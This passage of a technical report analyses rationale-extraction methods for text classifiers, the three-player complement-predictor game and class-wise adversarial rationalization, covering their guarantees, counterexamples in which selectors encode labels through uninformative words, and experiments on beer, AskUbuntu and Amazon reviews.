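On AskUbuntu, the program ranks candidate questions by their relevance to a new question. Like Lei and colleagues, Yu and colleagues used only the body of each question. But they did not first train a network to predict titles from bodies, as Lei and colleagues had, because a title can be seen as the rationale for its body and might leak information into the task. They scored the rankings by mean average precision (MAP). For each relevant question in a ranking, MAP takes the percentage of questions from the top down to that one that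 are relevant. It averages these percentages within each ranking and then across rankings, so a perfect score is 100. With every word hidden, the score was still 39.0, because even an arbitrary order puts some relevant questions near the top. The full text scored 51.6, so the useful range is only about 13 points.

The ordinary two-player method kept 20% of the words as rationales, which scored 43.6. The discarded words, or complements, scored 47.8, so they were more useful than the rationales. If the conditional entropies follow the same order, this model fails the comprehensiveness condition for every positive margin. Adding the complement predictor raised the rationale score to 48.6 and lowered the complement score to 46.1, making the rationales slightly more useful than the complements. Most of this change came from the 5.0-point gain in the rationale score.

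With the introspective selector, the rationale scored 45.1 and the complement scored 49.3. After Yu and colleagues added the complement predictor, the scores were almost equal, at 48.6 and 48.4, so the condition would hold only for a very small margin, if at all.

Yu and colleagues give two reasons for the high complement scores. One is that joint training ended early, as described above, which may have left the selectors undertrained. The other is that questions contain many informative words, so a selector may be unable to fit them all into its rationale. The second reason seems plausible for a technical forum, where a program's name, an error message and a version number could each help to match two questions. But the comparison with the two-player method suggests that it doesn't fully explain the scores. A complement has an advantage because it contains four times as many words as the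 rationale, yet a better selector raised the rationale's score by five points under the same length limit.

### What people could guess from the leftovers

Yu and colleagues also asked two people who were not authors of the paper to judge complements of appearance passages. They replaced each selected word with an asterisk and shuffled the outputs of two models so that the evaluators couldn't tell which model had produced a text. For each text, an evaluator first guessed whether the review was positive or negative, then answered "unknown" if the remaining words didn't give enough evidence and the guess was random. Yu and colleagues asked for the guess first because people who can answer "unknown" right away may do so to save time.

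| Model | "Unknown" answers | Correct guesses, all texts | Correct guesses, excluding "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, ordinary selector | 43.5% | 63.5% | 69.0% |
| Introspective selector with complement predictor | 54.0% | 58.0% | 66.3% |

A comprehensive selector should produce many "unknown" answers and about 50% correct guesses. The second model came closer on both measures, and the difference in "unknown" answers was statistically significant (p < 0.005). Yu and colleagues do not mark the difference in correct guesses as significant. On a subset of 50 texts, the two evaluators agreed 76% of the time about whether to answer "unknown", so the judgement was far from clear-cut.

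The percentages also imply that evaluators guessed correctly on about 56% of the texts they called "unknown" for the two-player model and 51% for the other model. The "unknown" answers for the second model therefore look like real guesses, while some of the two-player complements may have contained hints that the evaluators used but did not trust.

Human judges are useful here because they weren't trained on the masks, so they can't have learned a private code or a pattern in the gaps. This may be why they did worse than the networks, whose complement accuracies for the same two models were 74.6% and 73.6%. The networks could also have learned weak cues from 12,000 training passages, such as which colours tend to go with high ratings.

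But the study doesn't isolate the effect of the complement predictor, because the two models also use different selectors. Introspection alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, since it raised complement accuracy to 85.8% without a complement predictor. It could still have helped when combined with one, by indicating which opinions to select. The study could have separated the two effects by showing evaluators complements from the ordinary selector trained with a complement predictor.

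## What does the three-player game guarantee about comprehensiveness?

In the tests, selectors trained against a complement predictor still left a good deal of evidence unselected. Yu and colleagues nevertheless call their game "theoretically guaranteed" to be able to find rationales that meet their three conditions. The guarantee is a theorem about the minimum of the selector's loss. The theorem is correct once its sign errors are corrected, but it depends on assumptions that may not hold in real training. The comprehensiveness condition also permits some rationales that most readers would call incomplete or misleading.

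### The theorem and its proof

Call a rule that assigns a mask to every text a selection scheme. Theorem 1 in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* states that a scheme that is sufficient, comprehensive and compact is a global minimizer of the selector's objective. The proof takes the terms of the objective one at a time and finds the lowest value of each:

1. The predictor's loss, L_p. With an ideal predictor this equals H(Y|R). The selector computes R from the text, so R cannot leave less uncertainty about the label than the text does, and H(Y|R) ≥ H(Y|X). The difference is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(Y|X) and p(Y|R), which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree. L_p therefore reaches its floor, H(Y|X), exactly when the rationale is sufficient.
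2. The hinge. With an ideal complement predictor, L_c equals H(Y|R^c), so the hinge is max(H(Y|R) − H(Y|R^c) + h, 0). It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the comprehensiveness condition holds.
3. The penalties on length and switches. These are never negative either, and both are zero exactly when the rationale is compact.

The total therefore cannot fall below H(Y|X), and a scheme that meets all three conditions reaches that value. This proves the theorem. (The printed proof carries over the sign error in the losses, so its version of the inequality in step 1 is backwards. The argument works with positive entropies.)

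The theorem shows that good rationales give a minimal loss. A developer needs the converse, that a minimal loss implies good rationales, because training can at best minimize the loss. The same proof gives the converse if all the weights are positive and at least one scheme meets the three conditions. The minimum loss is then H(Y|X), and a scheme can reach it only if every term is at its lower bound, which means the scheme meets all three conditions.

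The argument also applies to schemes whose total is only close to H(Y|X). If the total is within 0.1 of H(Y|X), no term can exceed its floor by more than 0.1. With λ_gap = 1 and h = 0.5, the complement must then leave at least 0.4 bits more uncertainty about Y than the rationale does.

### What the proof assumes

If no scheme meets all three conditions, the theorem is vacuously true. The lowest total is then above H(Y|X), and every minimizer violates at least one condition; which ones depends on the weights. This happens when the margin is too large for noisy labels, as in the earlier example of inconsistent reviewers, or when the evidence doesn't fit within the length limit.

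The proof also assumes that both predictors extract all the information about the label in their inputs. Even if the predictor misses some of this information, a low loss on new texts still means that the selections determine the label. But the guarantee fails if the complement predictor misses some, because its loss can then be high while the evidence is still in the complement.

Suppose every review contains one of four phrases, all equally common. "Quite good" and "not bad" occur in positive reviews, and "not good" and "quite bad" in negative ones. No single word predicts the label, since "good" is positive after "quite" and negative after "not". A complement predictor that gives each word a fixed score and adds up the scores can do no better than chance, so its loss is 1 bit even when its input includes the whole phrase. The selector could then use the first-word/last-word code and leave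 every phrase in the complement, and the hinge would still be zero.

The LSTMs in Yu and colleagues' experiments take word order into account and can learn such pairs. But every real network misses some patterns, and the guarantee covers only evidence that the complement predictor can learn to use.

Another mismatch is that the proof uses cross-entropy, while the program rewards the selector for accuracy. With accuracy, the same steps show only that the rationale must support the same most likely label as the full text, not the same probabilities. In the earlier "murky" and "dull" example, a negative label is either 52% or 98% likely given the full text, and 75% likely given the two words alone. A predictor that always answers "negative" is right 75% of the time with either input, so the predictor's part of the reward is already at its maximum. But the rationale isn't sufficient, because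 the two words leave 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label, while the full texts leave only 0.57 on average.

Accuracy can also miss evidence in the complement when one label is rare. If 10% of comments are attacks, words in the complement that raise the probability of an attack from 10% to 45% don't change the most likely label, so they don't change the complement predictor's accuracy.

### Whether training reaches the minimum

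The theorem doesn't cover training, so the selector may never come near the minimum. The two-player method shows how far training can fall short of a comparable guarantee. With sufficiently expressive networks, the global optimum of its loss selects the words with the most information about the label. But *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* proves that this loss is concave in the selector's probabilities if the predictor is always the best one for the current selector.

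For a fixed predictor, the average loss is a linear function of the selection probabilities. If the best predictor is used at every point, the loss is the minimum of many linear functions, which is concave, or arch-shaped. Such a curve can have a low point at each end, where the selector always makes the same choice, and gradient descent can stop at the worse one.

The paper illustrates this with a choice between two sentences, the first more informative than the second. The loss is 1 if both networks have settled on the first sentence and 2 if both have settled on the second. But if the predictor has learned only from the second sentence, switching the selector to the first raises the loss from 2 to 10. So the selector doesn't switch, and the predictor never learns from the more informative sentence.

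The complement predictor's loss enters the selector's objective with a minus sign, so the proof of concavity doesn't carry over to three players. The objective still needn't be convex, however, and poor stopping points remain possible. In the two-sentence example, suppose the complement predictor has learned from the first sentence, which is the current complement, and its loss follows the paper's pattern of 1 on the familiar sentence and 20 on the other. With h = 0.5, the selector's loss is 2 + 1.5 × λ_gap if it stays with the second sentence. If it switches, its loss is 10, because the complement predictor then receives the unfamiliar sentence and the hinge falls to zero. Switching therefore lowers the selector's loss only if λ_gap is above about 5.3. Even then, part of the reduction comes from giving the complement predictor a sentence it hasn't learned from.

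*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* also produced this failure on purpose. It first trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance, then jointly trained the two-player method to find evidence about palate. After 20 epochs of pretraining on first sentences, the selector kept the first sentence in every test review, although only 0.2% of the reviews had their annotated palate evidence there. Its F1 against human annotations was 0.6, compared with 51.0 under the paper's ordinary training. The starting point doesn't affect the global minimum, so the theorem about that minimum couldn't have predicted the difference. The paper did not repeat this test with a complement predictor.

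### An average can hide incomplete rationales

Even at the minimum, many rationales can omit decisive evidence. Suppose the two labels are equally common, 40% of reviews contain two phrases that each settle the label, and the other 60% contain one. The selector always keeps exactly one phrase, and the gaps reveal nothing. L_p is 0, because any of these phrases is enough. In the 60%, the complement contains no evidence and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. In the 40%, the second phrase is still there and leaves none. The average is

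H(Y|R^c) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 bits

With h = 0.5, the hinge is max(0 − 0.6 + 0.5, 0) = 0. If the phrases are within the limits on length and switches, this selection meets all three conditions and is a global minimizer. Adding the second phrase would not lower the selector's loss, and someone who reads a single rationale cannot tell whether it is incomplete.

The condition allows this because it applies to an average over texts. If L_p is 0 and the margin is h, the complement can fully determine the label in a fraction 1 − h of the texts, as long as the complements of the other texts contain no evidence about the label. With h = 0.5, that is half of the texts.

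A higher average does limit how many texts can fall far below it. If the average is at least 0.9 bits, at most 20% of complements can leave half a bit or less, since a larger share would pull the average below 0.9. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* uses the same kind of reasoning, Markov's inequality, to draw conclusions about most individual selections from the average quality of selected features.

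Applying Yu and colleagues' condition to each text separately would be too strict. Some reviews are ambiguous even in full, with a label probability close to 0.5. Their rationales leave almost 1 bit of uncertainty, the maximum for a binary label, so no complement can leave half a bit more.

The comprehensiveness score is calculated separately for each text. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 when it receives a decisive phrase and 0.5 when it doesn't. In the example, the score is 0.49 for the 60% of reviews with one phrase and 0 for the 40% with two. The average of 0.29 is of little use to a developer, but the individual scores identify every incomplete rationale. A developer could also identify them by training a classifier on the complements and recording its confidence for each text.

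Some later work attributes a stronger guarantee to the game than the theorem proves. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) defines a rationale as comprehensive if one cannot infer the correct label from the unselected words, and describes training the selector to fool the complement predictor as a way to enforce this. But in the example, the label is obvious from the unselected words in 40% of reviews even though the selector is at a global minimum.

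The stronger definition requires H(Y|R^c) = H(Y), meaning that the complement leaves as much uncertainty as having no text. A sufficient rationale meets this definition if the margin is the largest the data allow, H(Y) − H(Y|X). This maximum is 1 bit in the example with two phrases, and 0.47 bits if the full text leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty. A developer can estimate it from the loss of a full-text classifier. The estimate will usually be somewhat low because the loss overstates H(Y|X), but a low margin is safer than one that no selector can meet.

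### When the evidence exceeds the length limit

Suppose that every review contains two decisive phrases and the length limit leaves room for only one. Whichever phrase the selector keeps, the other stays in the complement. Both L_p and L_c are 0, and the hinge is h. With h = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × λ_gap for either choice, so the complement predictor doesn't help the selector choose between them.

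The first-word/last-word code also has L_p = 0 and L_c = 0, so it incurs the same penalty. No scheme within the limit meets all three conditions, so the guarantee and the protection against degeneration both fail. The objective then gives the same score to a selector that keeps a real reason and one that keeps an arbitrary word.

This tie is exact only because both phrases are decisive. Suppose one phrase settles the label and the other agrees with it 80% of the time. Keeping the decisive phrase leaves the complement predictor with a loss of 0.72 bits, and the hinge is zero. Keeping the weaker phrase gives a hinge of 0.72 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.22. The complement predictor therefore still helps the selector choose the best evidence when the phrases differ in strength. A developer can also restore the guidance by loosening the limit. Since the limit is a penalty rather than a fixed rule, raising λ_gap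 far enough has a similar effect.

Film reviews resemble the case with two decisive phrases. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* describes their human annotations as often "over-complete", because they contain several phrases that each predict the label well. In its tests, adding the complement predictor raised recall of the words annotators marked only from 21.1% to 26.0%, so about three quarters of them stayed outside the rationale. Tight limits on the rationale are probably not the whole explanation, since the limits (20% of the words, in at most ten pieces) were chosen to match the human annotations. The selectors may also have converged to a poor solution.

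### Codes that the condition excludes

Yu and colleagues can fairly reply that they introduced the condition mainly to exclude degeneration, and that it works for a plain code. Suppose a selector keeps only uninformative words, so the complement still reveals as much about the label as the full text does: H(Y|R^c) = H(Y|X). The rationale cannot leave less uncertainty than the full text, so H(Y|R) is at least as large as H(Y|R^c). The condition requires H(Y|R^c) to exceed H(Y|R) by h, which is impossible for any positive h. This holds whether the code uses positions, punctuation or the choice of word.

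More generally, any selection that meets the condition satisfies

H(Y|R^c) ≥ H(Y|R) + h ≥ H(Y|X) + h

Removing the rationale must therefore deprive an ideal classifier of at least h bits of information about the label. This guarantee holds whenever the final masks meet the condition, even if training hasn't reached the minimum. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen et al.), though critical of the game, agrees that it prevents a selector from communicating through uninformative features while leaving the informative ones in the complement.

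### Codes that survive

However, the selected words that remove evidence from the complement need not be the ones the predictor uses to identify the label. A selector can select one word of a decisive phrase, leaving the rest useless to the complement predictor, and then select a different word as a code for the label.

Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample with four film reviews, in which the selector uses the word "The" to signal a negation. The following four reviews show how the trick works:

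| Review | Label | What the selector keeps | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was quite good | Positive | good | The film was quite · |
| The film was not good | Negative | The, good | · film was not · |
| The film was quite bad | Negative | bad | The film was quite · |
| The film was not bad | Positive | The, bad | · film was not · |

The four selections are all different, so the predictor can learn that "good" alone means positive and "The" with "good" means negative, which makes L_p 0. Each complement occurs once with each label, so no classifier can predict the label from it better than chance, and L_c is 1 bit. The hinge is zero for every margin up to 1 bit, so raising the margin can't exclude this code. Even the stronger definition of comprehensiveness holds.

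Yet none of the selections is evidence for its label. Half of the reviews that contain "good" are positive, and so are half of those that contain both "The" and "good". A person given "The … good" as the reason for a negative label would not know what it meant.

A selector that keeps "quite good" or "not good" has the same losses as the code. The limit on switches separates them only if it is very strict, because the mask for "not good" has one switch and the mask for "The … good" has two. A penalty on every kept word, like the one Lei and colleagues used, would give the code a lower loss, because it keeps 1.5 words per review on average instead of 2.

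Wäldchen and colleagues argue that a proof has to exclude this possibility, without claiming that it is likely in practice. They expect relationships in which one word reverses the meaning of another to be especially common in text. But the selected words overlap with real evidence ("good" is half of "not good"), so they suggest that a more careful formulation of the objective might solve the problem. They also describe a separate difficulty, which they call asymmetric feature correlation, that affects both Yu and colleagues' game and their own. It arises when a set of features is spread over many texts of one class but concentrated in a few texts of the other.

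A code can also use punctuation that is unrelated to the evidence. The following example is original to this report. Each review opens with one of four equally common phrases, "quite good", "not bad", "not good" or "quite bad", followed by neutral text with 21 punctuation marks. Each mark is equally likely to be a comma or a full stop, independently of the label and the other marks. The selector keeps the first word of the review and one punctuation mark. It picks a random comma if the review is positive and a random full stop if it is negative.

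The kept mark determines the label, so L_p is 0. The first word is missing from the complement, and the "good" or "bad" that remains reveals nothing without it. The only other clue is the gap where the selector removed a mark. Suppose k of the 20 remaining marks are commas. If the review is positive, the selector removed one of k + 1 commas, and the probability that it chose this one was 1/(k + 1). If the review is negative, it removed one of 21 − k full stops, with a probability of 1/(21 − k). By Bayes' rule,

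P(positive | complement) = (21 − k) / 22

With 10 commas left, the probability is exactly 0.5. With 8 it is 0.59, and with 12 it is 0.41. The average uncertainty over all reviews is about 0.97 bits. (This ignores roughly one review in two million that contains no mark of the kind the selector needs.)

The hinge is therefore zero for any margin up to 0.97 bits, and the code ties with a selector that keeps the whole opening phrase. Longer reviews with more punctuation bring the figure closer to 1. Limiting rationales to one piece would exclude the code, because the first word and the punctuation mark are normally separate, but it would also exclude many good rationales. In Yu and colleagues' tests on appearance passages, the rationales averaged four pieces.

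Both codes rely on the effect Liu and colleagues describe, in which selection makes an uninformative pattern predictive. The sufficiency condition doesn't exclude this, because p(Y|R) is defined over the rationales that one selector produces, not over the original texts. Liu and colleagues list Yu and colleagues' game among the remedies for degeneration that they say "can still fail".

Wäldchen and colleagues measure how often texts that contain the selected words have the same label as the text the words came from, which doesn't depend on the selector in this way. Both codes score 50% on this measure, and the complete phrases score 100%. Replacing the predictor with one trained on random masks, the check Jethani and colleagues proposed, would also expose both codes, because that predictor was never trained to associate the comma or "The" with a label.

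Complement accuracy would not expose these codes, since it would be at or near chance, as it would be for an ideal rationale. But a selector would have difficulty discovering the codes by trial and error, and Yu and colleagues' examples from the full method contain recognizable evidence such as "huge tan" and "thick lacing". Missing evidence seems the bigger problem in practice, because it can occur whenever a reviewer gives more than one reason.

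### Text that is only correlated with the label

As the relation-classification examples showed, the complement predictor also encourages the selector to keep words that merely correlate with the label. This limits how far a developer can fix incomplete rationales by raising the margin.

In the beer reviews, 40% contain two decisive phrases about appearance and the rest contain one. Suppose each review also has a comment on smell, which agrees with the appearance label 80% of the time. If the selector picks only the appearance phrases, and all of them, the complement leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label. With any margin above 0.72 bits, the selector incurs a penalty until it also picks comments on smell. A developer who sets the margin to 1 bit to catch every missing phrase therefore gets explanations of the appearance label that include comments on smell.

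Setting the margin to exactly 0.72 bits doesn't guarantee the right selection either. The selector can also meet it on average by removing everything, including smell, from 72% of the reviews and leaving a decisive appearance phrase in the other 28%. The developer would also have to know the strength of the correlation to choose 0.72.

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* tested an artificial correlation of the same strength by inserting a comma or a full stop at the start of each beer review, so that the punctuation mark agreed with the aroma label 80% of the time. The two-player method kept the first sentence in 99.9% of test reviews, although only 0.5% had their annotated aroma evidence there. A complement predictor should discourage this selection, because the real aroma evidence stays in the complement and predicts the label better than the punctuation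 does. But with a margin above 0.72 bits, it would also penalize a selector that kept the aroma evidence and left out the inserted punctuation. The paper did not run this experiment with three players.

Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same limitation, because features that carry a lot of information about a label may not cause it. In the census data they used, marital status and family relationship correlate strongly with sex, so a comprehensive explanation of a classifier that hired only men might list all three. An auditor looking for ways the classifier could discriminate indirectly would want to know about marital status and family relationship. But a brewer who wants to know why drinkers disliked the look of a beer doesn't need their comments on its smell.

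## How does class-wise adversarial rationalization work, and how well?

With a complement predictor, a selector has to keep whatever predicts the true label, including comments that merely correlate with it. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead trained selectors to find the evidence for each possible label. Their method, class-wise adversarial rationalization (CAR), also has an adversary, but it is a second selector that looks for the same kind of evidence in texts with the opposite label.

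### Evidence for each label

Many reviews contain reasons for both labels, like the earlier "murky and dull, but with a huge tan head and thick lacing". The two-player method makes only one selection per text, so its rationale either mixes the criticism with the praise or leaves one of them out. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Class-wise rationalization*, a plain-language account of the class-wise method, compares the task to choosing a hotel, where a traveller wants the pros and cons from the reviews as well as the star rating.

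CAR takes a text and a candidate label and returns words that support that label. For the review above it should return "murky and dull" when the candidate is "negative", and "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" when the candidate is "positive". Chang and colleagues call a rationale factual if the candidate is the text's true label and counterfactual if it isn't. So if this reviewer gave the beer a high rating, the praise is the factual rationale and the criticism is the counterfactual one. (The word "counterfactual" often refers to edited inputs, but here both rationales consist of words from the original text.)

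### Three players for each label

Let class 0 be the negative reviews and class 1 the positive ones. Three players search for evidence of a negative label:

| Player | Trains on | Output | What it maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual selector | Negative reviews | Words that should support "negative" | The discriminator's output |
| Counterfactual selector | Positive reviews | Words that should support "negative" | The discriminator's output |
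| Discriminator | Rationales from both selectors | Probability that the factual selector produced the rationale | Its own accuracy, measured by a log loss |

Another three players do the same for the positive label, with the two kinds of review exchanged, so there are six players in all.

The selectors read the full text, and the discriminator receives only the words they select. No player receives the complement (the unselected words) as its input, and no objective depends on what could be predicted from those words.

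If d(R) is the discriminator's output for a rationale R, the discriminator minimizes

−p(Y=0) × E[log d(R) | Y=0] − p(Y=1) × E[log(1 − d(R)) | Y=1]

where E[… | Y=0] is an average over negative reviews and E[… | Y=1] an average over positive ones. This is the usual loss in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces imitations and another learns to distinguish them from real examples. The selectors maximize

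Factual selector: E[h₀(d(R)) | Y=0]

Counterfactual selector: E[h₁(d(R)) | Y=1]

subject to limits on the length of the rationale and the number of pieces. The functions h₀ and h₁ both increase with d. They can be logarithmic, as in a standard adversarial network, but Chang and colleagues found that training converged well with h₀(x) = h₁(x) = x, so each selector's payoff is just the discriminator's average output.

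Both selectors are therefore trained to make a review look negative. This helps the discriminator when the review is negative, because a high output is then correct. When the review is positive, a high output is an error, so the counterfactual selector works against the discriminator and the factual selector.

### A word and a comma

Chang and colleagues analyze a simplified "bag of words" case, in which a review is just the set of words it contains. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and the word "murky" appears in 60% of negative reviews and 10% of positive ones. For now, the selectors can keep either this word or nothing.

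The factual selector keeps "murky" whenever it occurs, so the word makes up its rationale for 60% of negative reviews. The counterfactual selector can imitate this in only 10% of positive reviews, because it can't keep a word that isn't there. If the factual selector produces a rationale with probability a and the counterfactual selector produces it with probability b, the best possible discriminator outputs a/(a + b):

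| Rationale | Factual selector (a) | Counterfactual selector (b) | Discriminator's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "murky" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 |
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4/1.3 = 0.31 |

The factual selector's payoff is 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.31, or about 0.64. The counterfactual selector's payoff is 0.1 × 0.86 + 0.9 × 0.31, or about 0.36. With equally common labels, linear payoffs and an ideal discriminator, the two payoffs always add up to 1.

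The counterfactual selector can't do better than this. If it never kept "murky", the discriminator would treat the word as proof of a negative review and an empty rationale as stronger evidence of a positive review, and the payoff would fall to 0.29.

If the factual selector instead keeps a comma, which appears in 90% of both negative and positive reviews, the counterfactual selector can keep one exactly as often. The discriminator then outputs 0.5 for every rationale, and both selectors earn 0.5. The factual selector does better only with a word that is more common in negative reviews, such as "murky", because the counterfactual selector can't keep such a word as often.

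This is why Chang and colleagues claim that CAR "will not suffer from degeneration". In the two-player game, the selector can signal the class perfectly by picking a comma from negative reviews and a full stop from positive ones, because no other player can pick a comma from a positive review. In CAR, the counterfactual selector does this. It can also copy the first-word/last-word code, because positive reviews have a first word too.

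The same reasoning applies to codes that a complement predictor misses. In the four film reviews from the counterexample by Wäldchen and colleagues, the selector keeps "The" and "good" from "The film was not good" to signal a negative label. CAR's counterfactual selector can keep the same two words from "The film was quite good". It can also copy the other negative selection, "bad", from "The film was not bad", so the factual selector's payoff is only 0.5. If the factual selector instead keeps "not good" and "quite bad", its payoff is 1 because neither phrase occurs in a positive review.

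However, the payoff is slow to rise as the factual selector starts to use a good word. If it keeps "murky" in up to 10% of negative reviews, the counterfactual selector can match it and the payoff stays at 0.5. The payoff rises to only 0.53 at 30%, then to 0.64 at 60%. With an ideal discriminator and rival, a selector that has barely begun to use the word would gain nothing by using it slightly more often. Real players are not ideal, which may help training get past this flat region, but the analysis does not cover how training finds the best selection.

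### The theorem

The general theorem keeps the bag-of-words setting and adds an independence assumption. Once the label is known, whether one word appears in a review must not affect the probability that another appears, and the same must hold for the words in the rationales. The theorem has two parts.

Part 1 describes the counterfactual selector's best reply to any factual selector, given an ideal discriminator. For each word,

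rate in counterfactual rationales = min(rate in factual rationales, frequency of the word in positive reviews)

For each word, the counterfactual selector matches the factual selector's selection rate, up to the share of positive reviews that contain the word. For "murky", that share is 0.1.

Part 2 describes the factual selector's best choice when it anticipates this reply and has a limit on the average number of words it can keep. It picks a fixed set of words, W, and keeps them wherever they occur. Every word in W must be more common in negative reviews than in positive ones, and W maximizes

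E[h(p(X_W | Y=0) / p(X_W)) | Y=0]

Here X_W records which words in W a review contains. The ratio compares that pattern's frequency among negative reviews with its frequency among all reviews. The proof also assumes that the factual selector's objective is convex in all the selection rates together. Chang and colleagues state that this holds for linear and logarithmic payoffs.

Convexity makes it better to keep one word every time it appears than to keep two words part of the time. Suppose "dull" has the same frequencies as "murky", and the factual selector may keep 0.6 words per negative review on average. Keeping "murky" every time yields 0.64. Keeping each word in half of the negative reviews that contain it uses the same allowance but yields only 0.56. If the allowance doesn't divide evenly, the optimal selector may keep one word part of the time, but no more than one.

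With a logarithm in place of h, the quantity in part 2 is one half of a familiar formula:

I(Y; X_W) = p(Y=0) × E[log(p(X_W | Y=0)/p(X_W)) | Y=0] + p(Y=1) × E[log(p(X_W | Y=1)/p(X_W)) | Y=1]

This is the mutual information between the selected words and the label. The two-player method maximizes the whole sum, while CAR's negative group maximizes only the average in the first term and its positive group only the average in the second. Chang and colleagues therefore call the objective "class-wise mutual information". For "murky", the two averages are 0.19 and 0.24 bits, and the mutual information is 0.21 bits. Their program uses linear payoffs instead of the logarithm, which gives a related measure, the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the words' distribution in negative reviews and their distribution in all reviews.

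### Completeness for one class

An appendix lemma shows that, without a length limit, the best factual selector keeps every occurrence of each word that is more common in its own class. In the example, adding "dull" to "murky" raises the payoff from 0.64 to 0.73, so keeping both words is better than keeping "murky" alone. By part 1, the best counterfactual selector keeps the same words from every positive review that contains them.

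This form of completeness needs no complement predictor or margin. It covers the evidence for one label at a time, and the selectors for the other label have to find the rest. Without a length limit, it does not discourage clutter. The factual selector can add commas, or even words more common in positive reviews, without changing its payoff, because the counterfactual selector can match them. A length limit removes the clutter, but a tight one also removes real evidence.

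The lemma depends heavily on independence. Suppose every negative review contains "no lacing", "no head" or both, 40% contain both, and no positive review contains either. A selector that keeps just one phrase per review gives the discriminator conclusive evidence and earns the maximum payoff of 1, so there is no penalty for omitting the other phrase. Under the independence assumption, this can't happen unless one of the phrases appears in every negative review, because otherwise some negative reviews would contain neither. Real reviewers usually give at least one reason for their rating, so cases like this may be common. A complement predictor with a large enough margin would penalize the omission.

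### From six players to three networks

Chang and colleagues' implementation uses one selector network for each class and a single discriminator, which is fewer networks than the theory has players. The two selectors for a class should choose the same words at equilibrium, so they share one network, which receives the text's true label as an extra input. The discriminators for the two classes also share a network, which receives the class as an input.

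In the published NeurIPS 2019 reviews of the paper, one reviewer objected that this reduces the game to a selector and a discriminator, and wanted the paper to present it that way. Chang and colleagues maintain that the factual and counterfactual modes are separate players with different objectives. But with linear payoffs, both modes maximize the same discriminator output and differ only in which reviews they train on and which label they receive. The reviewer's simpler description therefore fits the program well. One network is trained to make every review look as negative as possible, and the other is trained to identify the reviews that really are negative.

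All the networks are bidirectional LSTMs with a hidden size of 100. The selectors decide separately for each position whether to keep the word, after reading the whole text. The program trains them with the straight-through estimator instead of policy gradient, and it alternates between the two classes:

1. Pass a batch of positive and negative reviews through the class-0 selector, with their true labels.
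2. Update this selector and the discriminator on the resulting rationales.
3. Do the same with the class-1 selector.

The constraints become two penalties:

λ₁ × |average share of words kept − α| + λ₂ × (average number of switches)

The first penalty grows when the selector keeps more or less of the text than the target α. Setting α to 10% therefore pushes the selector towards 10% even when the texts contain less evidence than that for the label. The penalty applies to the average, so individual texts can differ.

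New texts come without a true label, so after training, CAR always runs the selectors in factual mode. The class-0 selector receives the label "negative" for every review, and the class-1 selector receives "positive". Chang and colleagues justify this by the theoretical result that both modes should select the same words. They prefer factual mode because it has trained on more examples of the words it should find.

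But the label input was always correct in training, so when the class-0 selector later reads a positive review, it receives a combination of text and label that it never trained on. The paper doesn't compare the two modes, so it's unclear whether this harms the counterfactual rationales. The problem is smaller if a developer uses CAR to explain another classifier's decisions, since the appendix suggests using that classifier's prediction as the label and choosing the modes accordingly.

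CAR can also handle more than two labels. Each label gets a factual selector for the texts that have it, one counterfactual selector for all the other texts, and a discriminator. Chang and colleagues describe this version but prove nothing about it, and they test CAR only with two labels.

### Tests on Amazon reviews

To test both kinds of rationale, Chang and colleagues needed texts with marked evidence for each label. They found Amazon reviews of books and electronics with "pros:" and "cons:" headings, and automatically marked the first 100 tokens after each heading. For each product category, they trained on 10,000 two-star and 10,000 four-star reviews, avoiding the extreme ratings so that more reviews would contain both praise and criticism.

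The experiments compared CAR with the two-player method, which produces only factual rationales, and with a post-hoc method. The post-hoc method trains an ordinary classifier on full texts and freezes it. It then trains one selector to find words that raise the classifier's score for "negative" and another for "positive". These selectors were trained directly on the test reviews, which was possible because their training didn't require true labels.

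All figures are percentages:

| Reviews and method | Factual: words kept | Factual: precision | Factual: F1 | Counterfactual: words kept | Counterfactual: precision | Counterfactual: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, two players | 18.6 | 55.1 | 29.5 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Books, post-hoc | 20.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 | 27.9 | 70.2 | 47.4 |
| Books, CAR | 20.9 | 68.7 | 43.6 | 15.2 | 72.2 | 31.5 |
| Electronics, two players | 20.7 | 49.7 | 31.3 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
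| Electronics, post-hoc | 18.6 | 64.1 | 38.8 | 15.3 | 72.6 | 30.7 |
| Electronics, CAR | 21.2 | 70.0 | 46.4 | 10.2 | 76.4 | 23.1 |

CAR had the best factual rationales in both categories. Its counterfactual F1 looks much worse than the post-hoc method's, but the two methods' counterfactual rationales are not comparable in length. Chang and colleagues tuned the settings so that factual rationales would contain about 20% of the words, but let the length of the counterfactual ones vary.

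The scores for CAR imply that about 54% of the words in the book reviews counted as counterfactual evidence. CAR kept only 15.2% of the words, so its F1 could be at most 44 even if every word it picked was correct, which is below the post-hoc method's 47.4. On electronics, CAR's maximum F1 is about 30, again just below the post-hoc score. Precision is a fairer comparison, and CAR's was two points higher on books and four points higher on electronics. But CAR also kept fewer words, and precision often rises when a method keeps only its best candidates.

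In the book reviews, the factual evidence covers about 45% of the words and the counterfactual evidence about 54%, which together is nearly the whole text. Words picked at random would therefore have a precision of about 45% as factual evidence and 54% as counterfactual evidence. CAR's precision was 24 and 18 points higher than these baselines, while the two-player method was much closer to chance.

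### Tests on beer and hotel reviews

The beer and hotel reviews cover several aspects, and their human markings show only which words concern the aspect in question. They therefore test only the factual rationales. Each method kept about 10% of the words. The table gives F1:

| Aspect | Two players | Post-hoc | CAR |
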